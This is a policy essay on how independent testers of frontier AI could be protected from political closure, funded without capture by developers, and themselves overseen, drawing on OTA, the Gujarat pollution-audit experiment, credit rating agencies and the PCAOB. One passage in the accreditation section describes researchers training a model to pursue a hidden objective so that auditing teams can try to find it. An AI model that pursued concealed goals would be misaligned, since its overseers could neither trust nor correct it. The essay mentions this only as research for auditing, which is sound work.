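Congress once ran its own body for assessing technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created by statute in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the OTA, and the president had no power over its director. Its staff worked with outside experts to answer questions from committees on subjects such as missile defense and genetic testing. It produced about 750 studies.

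In 1984 a paper from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cast doubt on whether a space-based shield could protect the country from Soviet missiles, which angered supporters of President Reagan's program to build one. But OTA's closure a decade later had more to do with budgets. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies. The House voted in June 1995 to save a smaller version, but the final bill provided only enough money to shut the office down that September.

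Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still exists on paper and a single line in a spending bill could revive it. House appropriators tried in 2019 with $6 million, but the final law left the money out. The statute had protected OTA from the president and from formal abolition, but its opponents in Congress were able to close it by cutting its funding.

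The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a similar legal form. It too works for Congress under a statute and depends on Congress for its yearly budget. It survived losing about a quarter of that budget after the 1994 election, and is now more than a century old. In 2025, while GAO was reporting that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money, a House committee approved a bill to cut its budget by about half. The final law left the budget roughly level.

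Since GAO and OTA had such similar legal forms, their different fates probably depended on who needed them. Almost every committee uses GAO's audits, and lawmakers like to quote its estimates of the money it saves. OTA's studies often took more than a year, and a committee that had already voted could do little with them. An AI tester that worked for Congress would be safer if lawmakers needed its results for something routine, such as deciding which models federal agencies may buy.

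GAO's head also has unusual protection, with a single fifteen-year term that only Congress can cut short, and only for cause. As a result, GAO cannot enforce anything, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. The Library of Congress also serves Congress, but the president appoints its head, and in May 2025 Trump fired the librarian, Carla Hayden. If Congress wants to control an AI tester, it should choose the director itself, as it does at the Congressional Budget Office.

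### Horseracing and private bodies with public powers

A president can't fire the staff of a private body, so it would be useful if Congress could give a private tester the power to write rules for AI developers, inspect them and fine them. American horseracing has become the main test of how far Congress can go in giving such powers to a private body.

In 2020, after a series of doping scandals and horse deaths, Congress recognized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, and charged it with writing and enforcing national rules for the sport. The FTC oversees the Authority, whose board has four members from the industry and five from outside it. Opponents sued, arguing that the Constitution doesn't allow Congress to give government power to a private organization.

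In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them that the private body had too much control over the rules, because the FTC could reject a rule that clashed with the statute but couldn't rewrite one. Congress changed the law within weeks to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

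The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate trainers, search their stables and fine them, and the FTC can review a penalty only afterwards. The Sixth Circuit upheld this system in December 2025 because the FTC has the final decision. Past the Wire's *Three Times and Counting* reports that the Eighth Circuit has upheld it too. But on June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again. It reasoned that a later review can't undo a search, and that the Authority was using its powers "all without the FTC's say-so". It also noted that the government has much more control over the private body that polices stockbrokers, including the power to remove its directors.

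The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the Authority can keep working in most of that court's territory. In late August, Trump administration lawyers defending the Authority asked the Supreme Court to settle the conflict (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*).

Private bodies that only give advice are much less vulnerable to legal challenge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court let a private company help run a fund for telephone and internet access because a federal agency kept control. Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review* quotes Justice Elena Kagan as explaining that an agency with decision-making power "may enlist private parties to give it recommendations". An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be mostly advisory, since only the commerce secretary could suspend a model. An IVO that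 could itself suspend a model would probably face the same challenge as the Authority.

Sauer and colleagues defend the Authority's enforcement with the example of a jockey who uses the whip too often. The FTC can watch the same video of the race and reach its own decision. Checking an AI tester would be much harder. If an IVO had spent three months testing Heron, an agency would need its own experts and its own access to the model to reach its own decision. Without them, it would in practice have to accept the IVO's findings, and a court might conclude that the private body was really in charge.

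A private tester's powers are most likely to survive a court challenge when a federal agency can overrule the tester, but since *Slaughter* a president can take control of most of those agencies in a day. Being private protects the tester's staff and much of its expertise, but not the rules it applies.

### States, compacts and federal override

States can still protect commissioners in ways that Congress can't. *Slaughter* concerns the federal Constitution's rules about the president, so a state can protect its commissioners from its governor if its own constitution allows it. In California, for example, only the legislature can remove members of the Public Utilities Commission, and it needs a two-thirds vote of each house. An AI commission with similar protection could keep working through a change of governor.

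Several states could also found a body through a compact, which works much like a treaty. The United States Trotting Association, one of the groups suing over the horseracing law, would prefer a compact for its own sport. A compact needs the approval of every member state and sometimes of Congress, so it is slow to set up. One member's departure can also end it. New York and New Jersey founded a commission in 1953 to keep organized crime out of their shared port. New Jersey decided to leave in 2018, New York sued, and the Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in 2023. The commission closed that summer. Requiring members to give several years' notice before leaving would at least give the remaining members time to replace the money and staff.

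Countries that share an institution face the same problem. In January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization. A notice requirement dating from 1948 delayed the exit by a year, but the organization still had to plan for the loss of its largest funder.

The bigger threat to the states is federal preemption. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Congress came fairly close to doing something like this in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money can discourage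 states from passing or enforcing one.

Adding more states does little to reduce this risk, because one act of Congress could end all their systems at once. If the chance of such an act were 2% a year, the chance that any state system would last thirty years would be at most 55% (0.98³⁰), even if all fifty states had one.

There is a reasonable case for one national rule. A developer that has to satisfy fifty different audit laws will spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on safety, and the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone. But Congress could override state audits before any federal ones exist. If a federal law cancelled the Illinois audit on the day it passed, and officials then went three years without licensing an IVO, developers would have no audit duty of that kind. Congress could avoid this by making the override take effect only when the federal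 system is running, and by reviving the state laws if that system stops.

### Britain's choice

The UK AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, although ministers promised one in 2024. Two closures in other fields suggest that a statute would make it slower to abolish. The Audit Commission, which oversaw the audits of English councils, had a statute, so the government needed an act of Parliament to abolish it. Ministers announced the abolition in August 2010, but the commission didn't close until March 2015. Public Health England was part of the health department and had no statute. Ministers announced its end in August 2020, during the pandemic, and it closed about thirteen months later.

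In both cases the government got its way. The statute gave the Audit Commission more than three extra years, which may be long enough for an election or a change of mind. Here the change of mind came only in December 2024, when the government announced plans for a new Local Audit Office. By then, council audits had fallen so far behind that only about 1% of councils and similar bodies had published audited accounts on time for 2022–23, though there were also other problems, including a shortage of auditors.

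A statute protects an institution less in Britain than in the United States. An American president who wants to repeal one needs the agreement of both chambers of Congress, while a British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal any statute it chooses. Lewis's figures come from American agencies, so they may overstate what the British institute would gain from a statute.

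A British statute could more usefully give the institute a right to examine models, which it now does by agreement, and stop a minister from changing its purpose in a speech. A statute would have been a poor idea in 2023, when nobody knew what the institute should do, and it would have slowed hiring. Three years later the institute has a settled research program and a large staff, so the argument for waiting is much weaker.

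### The case against permanence

An AI testing body might not be worth preserving. The field hasn't agreed on what a rigorous audit involves, so a law that made today's arrangements hard to change would lock in many guesses. Even a careful bill can do this. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it.

Elected governments also have a good claim to control the bodies that regulate people. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that when officials use power badly, voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". This argument is strong for decisions such as how much risk to accept from a model that might also speed up medical research. It is much weaker for findings, such as whether Heron completed a hacking task, because voters have no interest in letting a president decide them.

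The usual remedy for bad designs is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It worked fairly well for the independent counsel, a prosecutor with wide freedom to investigate the president and other senior officials. By 1999 both parties had suffered from these investigations, and Congress ended the office by letting the law expire.

But a sunset clause can also end a program that almost everyone supports. A federal program that inspected about 3,000 chemical plants for their security against terrorism was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program lapsed.

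Repeated sunset clauses would put even a popular testing body at risk. If the body needed renewal every five years and had a 90% chance each time, it would have to be renewed five times to last 30 years. Its chance of lasting that long would be 59% (0.9⁵), before counting any other threat.

Scheduled reviews would provide most of the benefits of a sunset clause with less risk. The law would set a date for an outside reviewer to report on whether the body works, and guarantee lawmakers a vote on the reviewer's proposals, but the body would continue if they did nothing. Lawmakers might ignore the report, and a mediocre institution could then last for decades. Letting the detailed rules expire, rather than the institution itself, would help. A threshold or a required test could lapse after three years unless officials showed that it still made sense, and the old version could stay in force for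 a few months while they replaced it.

A first review in year five would come when Carpenter and Lewis found the risk of closure to be highest, and could give the body's opponents a chance to close it. A review in year three would leave time to fix the worst mistakes before then. If the body opened in 2027, that review would fall in 2030, which also avoids a presidential election year.

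## Who should pay for testing, and who should choose the tester?

Even a tester that no politician can close may depend on the companies it tests. Under the September accord and the main federal bills, the developer chooses and pays its own private tester. Lawmakers could separate these roles, for example by making developers pay while a neutral body chooses the tester. The best evidence for doing so comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

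### How developer-pays changes results without a bribe

The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill all forbid payment that depends on what a tester finds. A tester can obey this rule and still lose money by being strict, because the developer decides whom to hire next year. Suppose a tester earns $7 million a year from examining the imaginary model Heron, and has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a friendly report but a 60% chance after a harsh one. The harsh report costs it $2.1 million in expected income for the next year alone. This incentive exists without any bribe or threat, and the tester's staff may believe that money doesn't affect their judgment.

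Developers can also shop for a lenient tester, and this works even if every tester is honest. Suppose Heron has a dangerous flaw and each tester has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developer hires one tester, it has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it hires three and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³), provided the testers' mistakes are unrelated. This would be harder to hide if every test had to go on a public register before it started.

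A developer can also keep an awkward question out of the contract. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers might mistake for approval of the whole system. For example, a report might correctly find that Heron refuses to help strangers hack into a hospital, but not mention that nobody checked whether thieves could steal the model. Desai wants assessors to state in their reports what they did not test. That would help careful readers, but the developer would still decide what to exclude.

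Some financial ties between a tester and the company it tests don't appear in the testing contract. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed in 2001. Tech Policy Press points out that AI testers who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell.

### Credit rating agencies before and after 2008

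Credit rating agencies rate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until about 1970 they mostly sold their ratings to investors, who wanted them to be accurate. Then they began to charge the companies that issued the debt, which had an interest in high ratings. A bank selling a package of mortgages could ask several agencies what rating they expected to give, and hire the one with the highest.

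The commission that investigated the financial crisis for Congress found that in 2006 Moody's, one of the three big credit rating agencies, gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that got the top grade that year.

Payment wasn't the only cause, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency that charged investors might have made the same mistake. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money mattered. One found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The other compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings of the same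 companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Later reforms made changes around this arrangement but left it in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the big agencies to charge for their early reviews of mortgage securities, so they would earn money even if a bank didn't pick them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect the agencies every year, and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The SEC later barred people who handle sales from deciding ratings.

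Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to study whether a neutral body should assign rating agencies to complex securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never set up such a system. Issuers still choose and pay their agencies, and the same three agencies still dominate the market. Standard & Poor's paid almost $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle claims over their pre-crisis ratings. Both are still very profitable, so an inspector that depends on its clients can survive a disaster it helped cause.

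### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution control board. Originally, plants chose and paid their auditors.

Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

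Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for this kind of audit and randomly chose which would move to the new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
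| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None until late in the second year, and then only for research | 20% of readings, at random |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew these checks might happen but not where. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

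The old system produced unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% of readings exceeded it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but repeat measurements put only 19% there. A plant that passes narrowly probably attracts less suspicion than one that reports very low emissions.

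Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system were false passes, where the auditor reported a legal level of pollution but the true level was illegal. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second) and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the drop.

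About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Its size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system affect it a lot. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

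The dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report because the board responded most severely to them. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities, compared with below 10% when a reading was less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where a regulator was ready to act on them. The September accord on AI sets no penalty for a bad report, so honest audits under it might change developers' behavior much less.

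The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because plants in the new system got all of them together. Reported pollution in the new system did rise by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered on its own. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. Auditors could pass part of a higher fee back to the plant if nobody checked their work. Repeat checks would do less if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more business, and random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

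### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board adopted only part of this package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, and introduced random assignment and fixed fees only in 2015. By 2019 it hadn't introduced independent repeat measurements, and officials were reading the audit reports themselves. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but kept their old rules.

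Lawmakers writing rules for AI testing are most likely to copy random assignment and fixed fees, because these cost the government little, while repeat checks need money and skilled staff every year. Gujarat's permanent system lacks the checks that may have made the experiment work, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to it.

India's national rules from 2025 also assign environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs repeat audits by regulators and pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

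Checking testers' work would be harder for AI than for smoke. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two competent teams may disagree about whether Heron could help someone build a weapon. Paying testers a bonus for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare their results with, so it would suit tests with clear results, such as whether Heron completed a hacking task. There are also very few frontier developers and qualified testers. If only two testers can do a job and one is chosen at random, a developer that prefers the lenient one still has a 50% chance of getting it.

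### The case for letting developers choose

The nonprofit Fathom, which has promoted IVOs for two years, favors a competitive market of licensed testers. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* argues that a good market would reward rigor and better methods. A tester that invented a faster way to find security holes could win clients from one that used last year's tests. If a central body assigned the work instead, it might keep sending work to both.

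Developers also know which testers understand their systems. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes OpenAI's guidance that a model's performance also depends on the tools, memory and budget available to it. A tester that already knew Heron's setup might start within a day, while a new one might need weeks to learn it. If the developer planned to release Heron next month, that delay could push the tests past the release.

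In a related study, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's old market. But that market still produced false passes in 29% of readings, so the reward was too small to prevent them.

Fathom thinks that testing for catastrophic risks should be compulsory, and concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary testing more naturally. It reports that Anthropic's policy framework from June called for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. But Anthropic's draft bill in October left developers to choose and pay the evaluators.

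A neutral body could choose testers and still keep most of the advantages of developer choice. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. An AI tester could stay with a developer for three years, which would cover several models. The neutral body could give more work to testers whose findings held up later, and could let a developer reject one proposed tester if the developer published its reasons. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each developer to work with several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. The developer could choose one of these organizations and the neutral body another, so at least one report would come from a tester the developer hadn't picked.

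### Where the money could come from

Who pays and who chooses are separate decisions, but some funding sources make a neutral choice easier. The table shows how each would probably work for AI.

| Source of money | Who would probably choose the tester | Main strength | How the money could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment by the developer | The developer | Fast and simple | The developer hires someone else |
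| Taxes | The government | No dependence on developers | Lawmakers cut the yearly budget |
| Compulsory levy on developers | The government or a neutral body | Careless developers pay too | Lawmakers repeal it or let it expire |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Needs no new law | A large contributor leaves |
| Opt-in clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Combines funding, accreditation and assignment | Too few developers join |
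| Philanthropy | Donors or the tester itself | Can start quickly | Donors lose interest |
| Endowment | The endowed body | No need to raise money every year | Costs rise faster than investments |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer loses money if it misjudges | Insurers refuse to offer cover |

Taxes are the source of funding most independent of developers, since no developer could threaten to stop paying. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) favored more federal support for independent auditing and noted concerns that companies capture the auditors they hire. But Congress can end tax funding, as it did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment with one spending bill.

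### Drug-review fees

A levy on developers would resemble the fees that American drug companies pay. In the late 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug, partly because it had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies for applications and hire more reviewers with the money. Typical review times fell to roughly a year. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug with clinical data, and fees cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

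A company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take the application to a more lenient American regulator. This removes the worst incentives of a developer-pays system. But the industry still has influence, because the law that allows the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates review deadlines and other goals with the companies, and Congress usually accepts the result.

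The industry's priorities affected how the FDA could spend the money. For the first ten years, the law didn't let the agency use the fees to monitor drugs after approval, although patients needed that as much as fast reviews. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. An AI levy could have a similar problem if it paid for quick tests before release but not for investigations afterwards.

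Because the fees need regular renewal, the FDA may also have to send employees home if Congress acts late. In 2022 the FDA warned that this might happen, and Congress renewed the fees on September 30, the last day before they expired. The current law expires at the end of September 2027.

The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of tax money, which makes it harder for Congress to replace taxes with fees. This rule is well worth copying for an AI levy, which could have scheduled reviews instead of an expiry date. Developers could comment on the tests in public, like everyone else, but not negotiate over them in private.

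### Pooled funds and the clearinghouse

Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, each frontier developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year would each pay about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the testers, and move them to a different developer after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding a smaller one it already has for AI safety.

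Capital spending is an imperfect basis for the contributions. A developer that rents its computers may report little capital spending even if its model is the most capable in the world. The payments could also be very unequal. If five companies paid $10 million each and a sixth paid $50 million, the sixth would provide half the money. It couldn't choose its tester, but the fund's managers would worry about upsetting it. Because the fund is voluntary, any company could also leave after a harsh report.

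The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would run on an opt-in industry fee. It would assign auditors neutrally, so developers couldn't shop for lenient ones. The opt-in fee is its weak point, because careless developers have the most to fear from joining. Congress could make membership a condition for selling AI to federal agencies, which would attract most large developers, or it could make the fee compulsory.

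### Philanthropy and endowments

Donations let METR refuse money from frontier developers, but they can run out or create conflicts of interest. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal. At the planned rate of spending, the $7.5 million would last about 14 months. AVERI's donors included a company that insures AI and some employees of frontier developers. These ties matter less for AVERI, which does no audits, than they would for a tester. The complaints about effective altruism that Curi reported suggest that relying on a small circle of donors can reduce trust in a tester even if the donors never interfere.

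A tester could be funded by an endowment, a large gift that it invests so that it can live off the returns. The donor can't easily take the gift back, and the tester doesn't need to please developers or Congress. But it could also keep running useless tests for decades without losing income. Funding only part of its budget from the endowment would keep some pressure on it to do useful work. The tester should also sell any AI shares that a donor gives it, or its wealth would rise and fall with the companies it tests.

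### Compulsory liability insurance

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the law should require developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them pick their own safety auditors. An insurer that missed a flaw in Heron might have to compensate the victims, so it would have good reason to hire strict testers and charge careless developers more. Developers could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would risk larger payouts.

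In another article, LawAI explains that insurance improves safety when customers otherwise have too little reason to be careful. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner gets no reward for protecting them, but a company that insures the whole street benefits because it pays for fewer fires.

This argument is strong for ordinary losses but weaker for catastrophes, because insurers cap what they will pay. Suppose a $5 million test would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The test would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, so it is clearly worth doing. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only $1 million a year in expected claims, so it would skip the test. The policy would have to cover at least $5 billion for the insurer to recover the cost of the test within a year.

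Insurers also can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and cyber insurers never developed a proper way to verify customers' safeguards. So AI insurers may need good testers before they can set sensible prices.

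AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among the insurers that have asked to limit their cover for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. If the law required insurance and nobody sold it, frontier developers would have to stop work. Some people would welcome that, but elected lawmakers should make such a decision openly rather than leave it to insurers.

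There are several proposals for raising more money to cover AI catastrophes. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government program that would cover AI disasters and charge each developer according to its risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a defined disaster happens. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers who shared liability for one another's catastrophes might insure and monitor one another, much as the owners of nuclear plants do.

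All of these would still need someone to judge how risky each developer is. A government program could also face pressure to undercharge a favored company. Insurers are probably more useful as extra customers for test results than as the main funders of testing.

### A worked budget

Kahn's figures give a rough price for testing. AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff over two years, which is about $464,000 per person per year, including all of AVERI's spending and not just salaries. If each of six frontier developers needed 15 full-time testers, the system would need 90 people and cost about $41.8 million a year. An endowment that spent 4% of its value each year would need about $1.04 billion to cover that cost.

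These figures are based on guesses. A tester would probably spend more than AVERI, a think tank, on computing, security and staff whom developers also want to hire. The number 15 is an assumption, and the budget doesn't include anyone to oversee the testers.

| Assumption | Cost per year | Endowment needed at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 testers at AVERI's cost per person | $41.8 million | $1.04 billion |
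| 90 testers at twice that cost | $83.6 million | $2.09 billion |
| 180 testers at twice that cost | $167 million | $4.18 billion |

Developers could easily afford any of these. If each of the six spent $19 billion a year on capital, the low end of the range in the Tech Policy Press plan, a 0.05% contribution would raise $57 million, enough to cover the cheapest version. A 0.15% contribution would raise $171 million, enough to cover the most expensive one.

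The endowment may not keep up with the pay of AI experts, which could rise quickly. Suppose the investments earn 7% a year and the endowment spends 4%, so its value grows by about 3%. If the cost of a tester rose by 7% a year, then after ten years the endowment could pay for only about 61 of the original 90 testers. A levy linked to developers' spending would probably keep up better, since a boom that raised salaries would also raise the levy. The levy would shrink in a slump, so the body that collected it would need savings.

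Suppose one tester has three of the six developers as clients and each pays for 15 testers. It employs 45 people and earns $20.9 million a year. If one client leaves after a harsh report, the tester loses about $7 million a year, a third of its income. It must find another client among the few that exist or dismiss about 15 people. Savings equal to six months of its total costs would replace the lost income for 18 months. If it had no savings, its managers would know before signing the report that a third of their colleagues could lose their jobs because of it.

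In a pooled fund with equal contributions from all six developers, the same departure would remove a sixth of the money. If the fund spread the cut evenly, the tester would lose seven or eight positions instead of 15, and competing testers would lose the same share of their funding. A reserve equal to six months of the whole system's budget would cover the gap for three years. Under a compulsory levy, the developer would still owe its $7 million.

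## Who checks the testers?

Even if a neutral body chose the tester for the imaginary model Heron and paid it well, the tester could still do poor work. A hospital chain that reads the tester's report can't repeat three months of tests to find out, so someone has to check testers on behalf of everyone who relies on them. Most industries use accreditation for this. Since 2002, American accounting has relied on an overseer that can also punish bad auditors.

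### How accreditation works

Suppose a laboratory wants to sell tests of how well AI models can hack. It applies to an accreditation body, such as A2LA in the United States or UKAS in Britain, and lists the exact tests it wants accredited. Assessors read its procedures, interview its staff and watch them carry out a test. The laboratory must correct any faults they find. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit it. Assessors come back about every two years and reassess the whole laboratory within five.

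Accreditation bodies also need checking, so they review one another. Every few years, staff from accreditation bodies in other countries visit, examine the body's files and watch it carry out an assessment. A body that passes can join an arrangement whose members accept one another's accreditations. No independent organization oversees these peer reviewers.

Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish the rules for each link.

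| Standard | Who must follow it | What it could establish about AI testing | What it couldn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The laboratory correctly counted the hacking tasks that Heron completed | The tasks resemble real hacking |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgment | Qualified, impartial people examined the developer's security | Other qualified people would agree with them |
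| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Heron met a published requirement | The requirement is strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The accreditor assessed the tester properly | The accreditor understands frontier AI as well as the tester does |

None of these standards defines a safe AI model. They are easier to apply where somebody knows the right answer. A chemistry laboratory can show that its measurements are accurate by testing a water sample with a known amount of lead, and organizers can send the same sample to fifty laboratories and compare the results. To check AI testers this way, organizers would need a model with a known flaw.

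In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. An accreditation body could use models like this to test auditors, although a team that finds a planted flaw may still miss one that arose naturally.

Accredited firms can certify how organizations manage AI. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes an accounting and advisory firm that was accredited in July to certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers matters such as who is responsible for AI risks and how the organization reviews them. A developer could earn the certificate without anyone testing whether its model can be made to carry out a cyberattack.

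### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Before 2002, large American accounting firms reviewed samples of one another's audits every three years. A board funded by the profession oversaw the reviews, and no large firm had ever failed one. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report that became public in January 2002, a month after Andersen's client Enron filed for bankruptcy. Accreditation bodies that review their peers abroad do not compete with them for customers, but they too may hesitate to fail a body whose staff will later review them.

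Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $27 million of it for work other than the audit. This was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Enron's fees would not have exceeded a limit on any one client's share of revenue. But the partners in Houston depended heavily on Enron. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron and decided to keep it. They thought its fees could reach $100 million a year. When Carl Bass, a specialist in Andersen's standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off Enron work.

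Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents that autumn. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty. But by then the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people, had almost disappeared.

In July 2002, after a huge fraud at a second Andersen client, WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, instead of the managers. It also replaced the profession's own reviews of large audit firms with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

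### What the PCAOB can do

Congress created the PCAOB as a private nonprofit. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a company listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms, and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has also been able to fire the members without giving a reason.

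Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory levy on the companies whose accounts the auditors check. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the levy at $306.0 million for 2026, with public companies paying $280.3 million and brokers paying the rest. An audit firm therefore can't punish the board for a harsh inspection by withholding money. An overseer of AI testers could have the same protection if it were funded by a levy on developers, even if developers still paid their testers directly.

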